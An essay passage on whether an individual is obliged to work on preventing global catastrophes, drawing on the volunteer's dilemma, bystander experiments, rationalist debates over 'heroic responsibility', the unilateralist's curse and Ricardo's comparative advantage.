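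The limit can also excuse her for a different reason. As Schroeder reads Murphy, a person who would be better off if everyone complied has no duty to help when they don't. Suppose that with everyone's help Mara's own chance of dying early would fall by 2.5 percentage points, and that she could otherwise expect to live another 40 years. She would gain

0.025 × 40 = 1 year

of life in expectation, which is probably worth more to her than she would lose by spending a year in a different job. She would then owe nothing, precisely because other people's inaction has left her in danger. It makes more sense to measure her share by the work alone, as in the example of the 1,000 people, and to leave out what she would have gained if the others had helped.

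## When prevention really is someone else's job

When Mara says that "others are on it", she may mean that other people have accepted prevention as their job. That is often a good reason to leave something alone. If every nurse on a ward gave the same patient his insulin, just to be safe, the overdose could kill him, so one nurse is responsible for it and the rest rely on her. People who have trained for a job also usually do it better than people who are merely worried about it, and worried people can get in the way. After an earthquake, volunteers driving in to help may block the road for ambulances.

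People also get far more done when they don't constantly check each other's work. Mara boards planes without inspecting the engines because that is the mechanics' job. But this excuse depends on assumptions about other people, and it fails if those assumptions are wrong.

### When "it's their job" is a good excuse

Suppose Mara smells gas on the stairs of her apartment building. She phones the gas company's emergency line, warns her neighbours and goes to sit in a café. She doesn't have to attack the pipe with a spanner, because four things are true:

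1. The company has the job of dealing with leaks.
2. It is able to do that job.
3. It is likely to do it in time.
4. It would gain little from any further help she could give.

Mara's excuse for leaving a gas leak to the gas company weakens if the company is not responsible for it, cannot fix it, is unlikely to respond, or does not know something she knows. The gas might come from a tank that the landlord installed illegally, so that no company has the job. The fitter might be unable to find the valve, which Mara knows is behind the bicycles in the cellar. The company might have ignored three earlier calls. Or the fitter might be competent and already at work, but not know that a deaf man lives on the top floor.

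The first condition isn't always necessary. If a retired plumber from the second floor is already closing the valve, nobody needs Mara's help, even though leaks aren't his job. But she has to know that he is there. A role lets people rely on someone they can't see. The company keeps a fitter on call at night, and the tenants can complain if he doesn't come, whereas the plumber might be on holiday and nobody could blame him.

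Mara can rarely be certain about the other three conditions. How sure she needs to be depends on what could go wrong and how easily she can check. If a light bulb has failed on the stairs, she may assume that the caretaker knows. If there is a gas leak, even a 2% chance that nobody has phoned is too high to ignore, because a call takes five minutes. A global catastrophe would be far worse than a gas explosion, so she has a strong reason to find out who is working to prevent one, even though this might take a few weekends. She does not yet have a reason to take over the work.

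The fourth condition is easy to overlook. The people responsible for preventing pandemics may be competent and conscientious but still short of software engineers or money. Mara might be very useful to them by fixing their database, even if she would be useless in a laboratory.

### Who should act first

*Subsidiarity* is the principle that the person best placed to deal with a problem should act first. Others should support that person and take over only if they can't or won't do it. Catholic social teaching and European Union law both use versions of this principle, mostly to decide what central authorities should leave to local ones. Individuals can also use it to find a middle course between indifference and trying to do everything themselves.

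On the stairs, Mara would phone the company and look out for its van. If it hadn't come after 20 minutes, she would call the fire brigade and help to get people out. Each step is more trouble than the last, and she takes it only if the earlier ones haven't worked. If she didn't care, she would not even phone, and if she trusted nobody, she might start with the spanner. Phoning the company first also lets it tell her if she is wrong and the smell is coming from a drain.

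The hard part is knowing when the people in charge have failed. An absent van is obvious, but if governments fail to prevent human extinction, the proof will come too late for anyone to act. Mara would have to act on earlier signs, such as an emergency exercise that went badly or a warning system that lost its funding. But if she treats every disappointing news story as proof of failure, she will keep interfering with people who are doing their jobs.

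### Whether anyone has the job

Preventing some dangers is already someone's job. NASA has had a planetary defence office since 2016, and in 2022 it showed that a spacecraft could change a small asteroid's orbit. Mara can leave asteroids to NASA with a fairly clear conscience. Responsibility for other dangers is only partly assigned. The 2022 American law that defined existential risk also required two federal officials to assess such risks, which is much less than preventing them.

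Nobody seems to have the job of preventing human extinction as a whole. *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?* (Kellis, 2025), an article in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*'s August 2025 issue on extinction and health care, states that "no profession has adopted a duty to prevent human extinction". It also points out that people can set out to protect all of humanity without any training, although a surgeon needs nearly a decade of it before operating on anyone.

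The article discusses a fictional doctor, Dr B, who treats children and sees patients distressed by climate change. Dr B feels that doctors are unprepared to help them and calls a meeting at the state medical association, where some colleagues give up and leave. Dr B doubts that climate change would cause extinction, but wonders whether to spend a limited working life on threats to humanity instead of on individual patients, and considers leaving the kind of medicine most doctors now practise.

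Kellis proposes a new specialty, *extinction medicine*, which would let Dr B do this work while remaining a doctor. The main arguments are that extinction would kill every living patient and that prevention is the only option because nobody could reverse it. Health care may also add to the danger, since it produces about 4.4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Doctors would bring their knowledge of disease and experience of working in teams.

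With such a specialty, people could name who is responsible for prevention, but that alone wouldn't meet the other three conditions. Doctors could plausibly do a lot about pandemics, but it is less clear what they could do about nuclear arsenals or advanced AI that physicists and engineers couldn't do better. The specialty also doesn't exist yet, so Mara can't rely on it.

Dr B already has a role as the doctor of particular children. This limits how Dr B may leave more than whether Dr B may leave. Walking out in the middle of a child's treatment would be wrong, but doctors often change jobs, and they can give notice and hand over their patients. The duties of a role protect the people who rely on it, and another paediatrician can usually take on those duties.

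Whether the medical profession should adopt a duty to prevent extinction depends partly on why extinction would be bad. In *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, Kellis and Torres (2025) imagine two worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first and none in the second. On what they call *equivalence views*, the two catastrophes are equally bad, because nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence. Health professionals then have no special duty to prevent extinction beyond their ordinary concern with suffering and early death. On *further-loss views*, the second catastrophe is worse because it also prevents everything good that later generations would have had. A strong version of this view could imply that a large part of the health care workforce should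 stop treating patients and work on humanity's survival.

Kellis and Torres don't go that far. They are not convinced that humanity's absence would be bad in itself, but they think dying out would probably involve terrible suffering. They conclude that health professionals should do more to prevent extinction than they do now, without wholly neglecting current patients. This seems reasonable, and it doesn't depend on how much the far future is worth.

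Such a duty has precedents. The World Medical Association tells physicians they have responsibilities to future generations. During the Cold War, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War argued that doctors had a duty to prevent global catastrophe, and it won a Nobel Prize for its campaign. Kellis's introduction to the issue, *Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), credits the group with helping to halt the arms race. But its members were volunteers, and doctors who never joined broke no rule of the profession.

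The public mostly looks to governments to prevent human extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how much various actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.78 and companies 4.87. Social movements, non-profit organisations and influential individuals all scored just under 4, and typical citizens scored 3.04.

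These answers are about ability, and people may have duties they don't feel very able to fulfil. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* asked 183 Americans whether they had a moral obligation to prevent human extinction, and the average answer was 5.69 out of 7. The two surveys questioned different people, but many seem to accept a duty while doubting that they can do much to fulfil it.

Americans don't seem to think enough is being done, either. In another of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, and thought it should spend 11%. Someone who believes that can hardly excuse her own inaction by saying that the people in charge are dealing with the risk.

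### When a job has no owner

Subsidiarity is a rule for who should act first, but it doesn't help when many people are equally well placed. Suppose 40 tenants can smell the gas. One call would be enough, but nobody can tell whether anyone has made it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described situations like this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Each of *N* people gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts. Acting costs *c*, which is less than *b*, and only those who act pay it. Someone who phones gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who doesn't phone gets *b* unless everybody else also stays silent. If each of the others stays silent with probability *q*, that person can expect

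*b*(1 − *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>).

Suppose that everyone reasons in the same way and nobody has agreed who should phone. If phoning were clearly the better choice, all 40 would phone, and then each would do better by leaving it to the rest. If staying silent were clearly better, nobody would phone, and then each would do better by phoning. So the two choices must be equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*N*−1)</sup>.

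The chance that nobody phones is *q*<sup>*N*</sup>. If phoning costs a tenth of what it gains each tenant, the results are as follows.

| People | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding people makes everyone less safe, because each person's readiness to act falls by more than the extra people can make up for. The chance of failure rises towards 10% but never passes it. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applied the game to injured people in a building and likewise found that the chance of a rescue approaches a fixed value as the number of passers-by grows. The tenants don't benefit from one another's presence either, since each can expect *b* − *c*, the same as she would get by phoning regardless of what the others do.

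Assigning the job to one person would solve the problem. If the tenants had agreed that the woman in flat 3 reports leaks, she would phone and the others could safely stay silent.

Real people behave better than the model predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less often in larger laboratory groups. But cases where nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, while the model predicts they should become more common. According to a short review in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), this is the usual pattern in experiments.

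One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told the members of small groups that all but one of them had received a $10 bonus. Anyone could volunteer to give up a fixed sum of $1 or $4, and the member without a bonus would then receive as much as the volunteer had left. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid, 15% to 36% of people asked to volunteer at the first possible instant. Bergstrom and colleagues call them "let-me-do-it" types. Between 17% and 42% would not help even when nobody else could. Many of the rest were willing to help as a last resort but hoped someone else would do it.

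When a job needs only one person, a small minority of eager people is enough. If 15% of people always act, the chance that nobody does is about 20% in a group of 10, but only about 0.03% in a group of 50. In that case Mara could reasonably expect someone to phone about the gas, though she should still phone if she can't find out whether anyone has.

### When the job needs many people

One difference between preventing a global catastrophe and reporting a gas leak is the number of people needed. If 15 in every 100 people are eager to help, that is enough for a job that needs 5 in every 100 but not for one that needs 50. Bergstrom and colleagues say that eager volunteers can overcome the problem "unless widespread participation is needed".

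In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña study jobs that need several contributors, who can't get their contributions back if too few others join in. They show that if the number needed stays fixed, success becomes less likely as the group grows, even if people settle on the most favourable of the equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy.

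Some harms can be prevented only if nearly everyone helps. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) gives the example of a hacker who attacks an organisation, harming everyone in it, only if enough employees have left a way in. If taking care is easy enough, a group can settle into a stable pattern in which most people do it. But it can also get stuck with nobody taking care, since one careful person among the careless achieves nothing. The larger the group, the harder it is to reach the pattern in which most people take care from any other starting point.

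The other difference is what the volunteer gains. In Diekmann's game, even a selfish tenant would phone if she knew that nobody else would, because she doesn't want to be blown up. If Mara's whole career lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it improves her own chance of survival by the same amount. No selfish person would take the job for that, however few others were doing it. Prevention therefore depends on people who care about others or want to do the work themselves. Such people are probably much rarer when volunteering takes a whole career than when it costs $4. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, raising the cost from $1 to $4 reduced the share of eager volunteers from 22% to 15% when nobody would learn who had paid.

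So knowing how many people worry about extinction doesn't help Mara much in estimating how many are working to prevent it. Unlike the tenants, though, she can find out. Many organisations doing this work have websites and publish their spending, and she could ask one whether it has trouble filling vacancies.

### What bystanders do

Psychologists began studying the same problem in emergencies after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched and none had called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it led to a famous experiment.

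Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students in separate rooms discuss their personal problems over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, including one of a person who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. Of the students who thought that they alone could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, after 52 seconds on average. When students thought one other person was listening, 62% went, after an average of 93 seconds. When they thought four others were listening, 31% went, after an average of 166 seconds. This weakening of each person's readiness to act when others could act too is called *diffusion of responsibility*.

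The victim's chance of getting help also depends on the number of listeners, because any one of them can help. If each of *n* people helps independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the figures above, the victim would have had about an 85% chance of help by the end of the seizure from one listener, 86% from two and 84% from five. The additional listeners almost exactly offset the drop in each person's likelihood of helping, but they did delay help. Darley and Latané calculate that within 45 seconds a single listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all.

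Later tests have complicated the result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others made individuals less likely to help, by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, people watched a man on a screen become aggressive towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with a companion who shrugged it off. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

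Evidence from street cameras is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), analysed 219 recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, sometimes only with a calming gesture. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. With each additional bystander, the odds that somebody would help rose by about 10%.

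These recordings are compatible with the older experiments, since roughly three-quarters of the people present did nothing, and each of them might have been more likely to act if alone. But somebody in a street fight will usually get help from a stranger, and a crowd makes that help more likely. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* even concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies.

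We can't assume the same of global catastrophes. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people help more in dangerous emergencies because they recognise them faster and more clearly, but nobody can see a pandemic that hasn't started. In this respect Mara is more like a student listening to the intercom. Darley and Latané gave their students a list of thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds. The most common were that they didn't know exactly what was happening, that it must be some sort of fake, and that they didn't know what to do. People who read about the risk of extinction probably have similar thoughts. Prevention also requires strangers to work together for years, and *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* notes that there is surprisingly little research on how bystanders coordinate even for a few minutes.

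Many of the students who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to act. Mara may be in the same state, and her distress doesn't show that she has a good excuse.

Five of the students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, and all five still went for help. Five people are too few to prove anything, but their response is a useful example. They only had to make sure that someone who could treat the seizure knew about it.

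The students also said that the presence of other listeners hadn't affected what they did, although the results show that it had. Mara may be just as mistaken in believing that she stays out because competent people are handling the work. She may stay out only because other people are there. She can't settle this by examining her motives, but she could choose one danger, find out who is responsible for preventing it, and ask them what they lack.

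## Heroic responsibility and its critics

Suppose Mara does ask, and learns that many hospitals report unusual infections through a program that sometimes loses reports. She writes to the health ministry, which runs the program, and an official thanks her. Most people would say that she has done her part, and that if reports are still going missing a year later, the ministry is at fault.

Many rationalists would say she stopped too early. They take the idea from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In chapter 75 Hermione, who has been fighting bullies at school, thinks the responsible thing is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her deal with it. Harry answers that this is only what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. He wants Hermione to take *heroic responsibility*, which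 means that her job isn't finished until she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls for good. Telling a teacher doesn't excuse her, nor does obeying the school rules or trying her best. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility*, a reference page that quotes the speech, defines the idea as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what.

People who use the phrase can mean at least three things:

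- Mara is to blame for every bad outcome she might have prevented.
- If Mara has taken on a task, she should see that it gets done, even when parts of it are officially someone else's job.
- Mara has a duty to take on the world's largest problems.

Only the last of these would show that she must make preventing a catastrophe her work.

### Blame for everything

Harry does talk about blame when he tells Hermione that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". Taken literally, this is false, because Harry dismisses even good excuses. A surgeon who makes no mistakes and still loses a patient is not at fault.

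A commenter on LessWrong objected to heroic responsibility on mathematical grounds. Game theorists divide the credit for a joint result with the *Shapley value*, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have formed. The shares always add up to the whole, so if 20 people in identical positions together let something happen, each gets a twentieth, and anyone who thinks it was entirely her doing is mistaken. The commenter added that it can still be useful to act as if the whole outcome depended on you. Dividing responsibility this way works better for credit than for blame, since two men who murder a third are each guilty of a whole murder. But the commenter's argument does show that you can take responsibility for an outcome without a false belief about who caused it.

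Believing that everything is your fault can also do harm. Another commenter had a friend who made credible threats of suicide and told him it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He got out only by deciding that it was her job to fix her own life. Staying hadn't been helping her either. When someone asked whether it still counts as heroic responsibility if another person forces it on you, the commenter replied that Harry's speech makes no exception for that.

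By heroic responsibility, Yudkowsky probably meant forward-looking responsibility, which a person can take on without feeling guilty about anything. In 2012 he endorsed the replies in a Reddit discussion of the chapter, and HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes one of them. The commenter thinks it doesn't much matter whose fault something is, because responsibility is about "what you are willing to do about it".

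### Finishing what one has taken on

John Wentworth, who writes about AI on LessWrong, explained heroic responsibility in a November 2025 post by imagining that he owned a car dealership. When a customer complains about a faulty part, the sales, legal, garage and finance departments pass the complaint around because none of them is responsible for it, so dealing with it becomes the owner's job. If Bob, who handles the advertisements, doesn't send them out, the owner has to get him to do it or find someone who will. If an outside agency fails to do its job, the owner has to chase it. The owner can delegate any of this but must make sure it gets done. Wentworth's rule is that if nobody else is going to solve a problem, it is his job to see that it gets solved, regardless of whose job it officially is.

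Several readers replied that a business owner is a poor example because he already has the job and loses money if it isn't done. One suggested a junior employee in the legal department instead. She sees that the chief executive is too busy, so she asks one department head after another until one agrees to deal with the complaint, and she doesn't have to mend the car herself.

The same reader gave the real case of Edmund Dene Morel, who in the 1890s was a young official at Elder Dempster, a shipping company that served the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Morel noticed that the ships brought back a fortune in rubber and took out guns and manacles, and concluded that the colony was taking the rubber by force. Investigating this was not part of his job, but he left the company and campaigned against the abuses. In 1904 he founded the Congo Reform Association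 with Roger Casement, a British consul, and Henry Grattan Guinness, a missionary. Leopold had to hand the colony over to the Belgian state in 1908, and the association continued until 1913.

Morel showed the persistence that Harry asks for, but he didn't work alone, and he succeeded largely by persuading others to act. It is less clear that he had a duty to do all of this. He may well have owed it to the Congolese to stop helping a company that shipped guns to their oppressors. Campaigning for more than ten years went far beyond that, and few people would blame a clerk who had resigned, told a newspaper what he knew and found another job.

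One reader of Wentworth's post objected that countless problems will never be solved by anyone, so the rule seems to make it everyone's job to solve all of them, which is absurd. The reader suggested that the rule might mean only that people should work where they can do the most good, or where they have a comparative advantage, but asked how it would then differ from ordinary effective altruist advice and what would be heroic about it.

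Others answered that heroic responsibility covers every part of the problems a person has taken on, but not every problem there is. On this view, she takes it on by choice, and if she declines, she hasn't failed in a responsibility, even though the problem may go unsolved.

This answer keeps the rule from being absurd, but it also means that Mara's friend cannot use it to show that she must act. Mara has not taken responsibility for preventing a global catastrophe, so heroic responsibility requires nothing of her yet. Her friend can still say that she ought to take it, but he would have to argue for that from the duty to help others.

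Even deciding to take something on may not oblige Mara to continue. A man who resolves to learn Greek and gives up after a month has wronged nobody. But if Mara tells the hospitals that she will get the program fixed, and they stop pressing the ministry themselves, they are relying on her much as they would rely on a promise. She could still withdraw, but she would have to tell them. One of Wentworth's readers counted knowing when to give up as part of heroic responsibility. The dealer's advertisements, for example, might not be worth running.

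### Supporting roles

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg was an intensive-care nurse in Canada when she wrote about heroic responsibility in 2014. She had accepted the idea herself but didn't intend to tell the competent, caring nurses on her unit about it, because she predicted they would either feel she was looking down on them or burn out trying to live by it. A reader pointed out that an inventor has to succeed only once, while patients keep arriving. If looking after them properly takes 24-hour shifts, a nurse who ignores the toll on herself will work those shifts until she collapses. The reader also thought that a nurse who trusts her hospital should mostly help it work well as a whole.

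In *The Importance of Sidekicks*, published a few months later, Dixon-Luinenburg defended people who would rather help someone else succeed. She compared herself to Samwise, Frodo's companion in *The Lord of the Rings*. Other rationalists had told her, in effect, that she owed it to the world to become ambitious. She thought this was unkind, and untrue because heroes need helpers and there are far too few good ones. Yudkowsky agreed, and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes.

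Another reader worried that people who see themselves as heroes would exploit those who see themselves as sidekicks. This is a real danger if the helper is loyal to a person rather than to the work. Sarah Constantin, whom Dixon-Luinenburg quotes, observed that Sam isn't blindly loyal. He stands up to Frodo, and he makes sure the mission succeeds even when Frodo is failing.

A helper can therefore take responsibility in Wentworth's sense. If Mara ran payroll for a pandemic charity and the payroll system broke down one Friday night, she would take responsibility by making sure the staff got paid, even if the bank was at fault. She wouldn't have to consider whether she should be running the charity.

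### A hundred people and one problem

Some people still want effective altruists to take responsibility for the world's largest problems. One of them, the Effective Altruism Forum user kuhanj, argued for this in a 2025 talk to organisers of university groups, quoting Harry's speech and complaining that the movement was too cautious and too attached to small improvements. While condemning the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for its reckless and unethical conduct, kuhanj thought the movement lacked FTX's ambition and urgency.

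Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed. In a comment collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that this was exactly why he didn't want to encourage heroic responsibility, though he often takes on that mindset himself. He argued that 100 people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve all of it, while 100 people who each try to solve the whole problem might solve only 0.01% each, or 1% in total. He expected many of the second group to make things worse. He also thought such people tend to cut corners, undervalue management and maintenance, and leave useful jobs that won't solve everything. They may tell themselves that a bet would be worth taking even with a 1% chance of success, when the real chance is one in a million.

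kuhanj replied that people do much more harm by taking too little responsibility. The harm is just harder to see, because it comes from things they fail to do. kuhanj had also never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything. Shah answered that he was advising only effective altruists, and agreed that it would be good if the rest of the world thought more as they do. kuhanj then accepted that heroic responsibility could be risky for people who already put impact first. By the end they disagreed mainly about how many effective altruists are like that. Mara has so far done nothing but write a letter, so she is in little danger of trying to do too much.

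Shah chose his figures to illustrate the point, and the favourable case assumes that the 100 people have divided the problem between them. Suppose instead that it has 100 parts and each person picks one at random. The share of parts that nobody picks will be about

0.99<sup>100</sup> = 37%.

If the problem is like building a bridge, where the finished parts are useless until someone fills the gaps, it helps if a few people look at the whole problem and notice what is missing. They don't have to do all the missing work themselves.

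### Whether the idea encourages a dangerous race

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, made a more serious charge in 2025. He cited an older comment by another reader, who feared that if many people did whatever it took to promote their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Dai extended this worry to people with biased beliefs, which includes nearly everybody. He thought that heroic responsibility, or something like it, was contributing to the race to build superintelligence, in which AI companies that believe or claim they are trying to save the world are forcing the change on humanity without its consent. He added that the idea seemed to justify Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in fighting the board that tried to dismiss him in 2023, if Altman believed the board was obstructing his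 mission.

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* similarly argues that determination makes a person more effective, whether the goal is good or bad. Its starker example is Osama bin Laden, who could have decided that it wasn't his job to lead a global jihad.

One reader thought that most powerful people, including Altman, are not taking heroic responsibility for the world. Altman seemed to this reader to want power first, while Elon Musk had historically come much closer to putting responsibility first. The reader thought that responsible people turn down power and money that don't help with their problem and keep working on it long after others would have given up, but that people who mainly want power switch to whichever cause is fashionable. Dai asked whether the difference matters much if power corrupts most people anyway. The reader named people with enormous influence whom power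 hadn't corrupted, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

Another reader answered that heroic responsibility never gave anyone permission to break moral rules. In other fiction, Yudkowsky wrote of a character that his "deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure", meaning that he won't abandon his moral rules even if keeping them means he will fail. On this view, anyone who starts an AI company to join a doomed race has misunderstood heroic responsibility. The reader also saw nothing unusual in a founder contesting his dismissal, provided he does so legally and ethically.

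This is a fair account of Yudkowsky's views, but it only partly answers Dai's worry about what happens when the idea spreads. In his speech, Harry says "whatever it takes" and leaves out the limits. Company boards, the separation of powers and informed consent requirements contain the damage that mistaken people can do. Someone who thinks it is no excuse that another person is in charge has a reason to override these safeguards whenever they get in the way. One participant suggested adding a rule against acts that some notable group would consider very harmful. Dai thought this was untried and might not work.

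Someone else objected that bad people would ignore Dai's warning, and that his argument would also count against teaching people to reason well. Dai replied that he wanted others to stop spreading an idea that weakens the existing safeguards, and wasn't trying to warn bad people.

Dai's claim about the race itself is less well supported. He offered no evidence that the founders thought in these terms, and he acknowledged that they might have got a similar idea elsewhere. Hope of profit might explain much of the race anyway. But he was right that someone who feels obliged to secure an outcome, no matter who is in charge, will be hard to stop if she is wrong.

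### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions don't remove this danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom could take a step that would affect all the others. They show that if each person acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, a problem they call the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises because one person is enough to take the step, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone.

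Suppose that 20 engineers, including Mara, independently discover that the hospitals' program also reveals which laboratories store dangerous viruses. Each considers publishing the details to shame the ministry into action. In fact this would do more harm than good, and each engineer has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

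1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%.

| Number of engineers | Chance that at least one publishes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

A larger crowd makes a rescue more likely in an emergency, but it also makes a blunder more likely if any member can commit it alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity*, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. People might instead decide together, for example, or defer to an authority. If the 20 engineers agreed that nobody would publish unless at least three of them were in favour, the chance of publication would fall to about 7.5%. If they required a majority, it would be about one in two billion. Either rule would offer much less protection if the engineers had all read the same misleading article, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

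Such a rule can also prevent good acts. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese consul in Lithuania, disobeyed his government and issued visas that let thousands of Jewish refugees escape. He might not have done so if he had needed his colleagues' agreement. Other people's inaction is a reason for doubt only if they have considered the matter and decided against acting, and officials who did nothing for the refugees were more often afraid or indifferent.

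Mara's 19 fellow engineers may each have considered publishing and decided it was too dangerous, so she should find out what they think before she does something she can't undo. But she doesn't need anyone's agreement to write to the ministry again, ask her representative to take up the matter, or offer to repair the program.

### Exhaustion and false guilt

Heroic responsibility can also harm the people who take it on. In *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, Crossman examines a line that rationalists like to quote from a novel: "Somebody has to and no one else will." Crossman admires people who think this way but questions both halves of the line. Some tasks don't have to be done, such as reorganising a badly organised book review, and sometimes somebody else will do what needs doing. For example, a rationalist was among the volunteers in a recent medical trial who let doctors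 infect them with dysentery. Crossman says others would have come forward if those volunteers had declined.

Crossman links the feeling that one has to act with burnout in the community, and says that even when people are dying, others still have a choice about whether to help. That goes too far, since a man who sees a child drowning in a pond plainly has to rescue the child. But Crossman is right that before people take on a job, they should ask how they know that nobody else will do it.

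Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, she writes that she often feels that saving the world is her job, and that she could do it if only she tried harder. She says this feels like compassion and duty but is really "a delusion of omnipotence". It helps her to remember that she didn't cause the danger, and that many other people must also do the right thing. Usually she then cries, because everyone might die even if she does her best. A few minutes later she can go back to work calmly.

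Elmore's guilt is false because she blames herself for something she never controlled. But guilt about catastrophic risk can be warranted, as it would be if Mara could easily have helped and didn't bother.

In another essay Elmore describes how this attitude affects the work. People drawn to her group often grow frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather hope for a tweet or video that suddenly changes many minds. She suspects that some of them tell themselves they only have to hold on for three years, by which time they will have won or died. Some are so burnt out that they can come to see an advantage in dying. Elmore wants people to live good lives while they contribute to a longer campaign. When a reader asked whether this meant giving up on the cases where disaster comes soon, she wondered whether people who were panicking were doing any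 real work on those cases.

She bases her advice on what she has seen in herself and the people around her, but arithmetic also supports it. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks a year and burns out after two years has worked 6,000 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week reaches the same total after three years and can keep going. The steadier worker therefore does at least as much unless the deadline is less than three years away.

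Only one of the three meanings, the resolve to finish what one has taken on, survives these criticisms, and it has limits. The person has to keep to ordinary moral rules, consult others before doing anything dangerous and irreversible, and be willing to hand the job over. If Mara has agreed to get the hospitals' program fixed, the official's thanks don't end her responsibility, and she should keep pressing the ministry until the reports stop going missing. If she only passed on a warning, she has taken on nothing more. Even so, a second letter would take her ten minutes, and she would need a good reason not to send it.

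## What comparative advantage is and when it applies

Suppose Mara decides to do more than write letters. She could look for a job with a pandemic charity, or keep her current job and donate part of her salary. A friend in effective altruism tells her to follow her comparative advantage, which she takes to mean doing whatever she is best at. Many people use the phrase this way, but this interpretation can lead them to the wrong job.

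A person has a *comparative advantage* in a task if she gives up less of other valuable work by doing it than someone else would. She therefore can't identify hers from her own talents alone, because she also has to know who else could do the work and what they would otherwise be doing.

### Cloth and wine

The economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), imagined England exchanging a quantity of cloth for a quantity of Portuguese wine. To make each of them, either country would need this many men working for a year:

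| | Cloth | Wine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs fewer men for both, so it has an *absolute advantage* in both. It can still make sense for the Portuguese to buy cloth that they could make with less labour themselves, because men who are weaving can't tend vines. The *opportunity cost* of making something is what a country gives up by making it. If we call each of the two quantities a load, the opportunity costs are as follows.

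| | Wine given up for a load of cloth | Cloth given up for a load of wine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England | 100 ÷ 120 = 0.83 | 120 ÷ 100 = 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 ÷ 80 = 1.13 | 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 |

England gives up less wine than Portugal does to make the same amount of cloth, so it has a comparative advantage in cloth. Portugal gives up less cloth to make wine, so it has a comparative advantage in wine. Neither country could have a comparative advantage in both goods, because a country that gives up little wine for its cloth must give up a lot of cloth for its wine.

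Both countries gain by specialising. Without trade, England needs 220 men to produce one load of cloth and one of wine. If it makes two loads of cloth and swaps one for wine, it needs only 200. Portugal needs 170 men without trade, and 160 if it makes two loads of wine and swaps one for cloth. Between them they free 30 men for other work. Both would gain at any rate of exchange between 0.89 and 1.2 loads of cloth for a load of wine.

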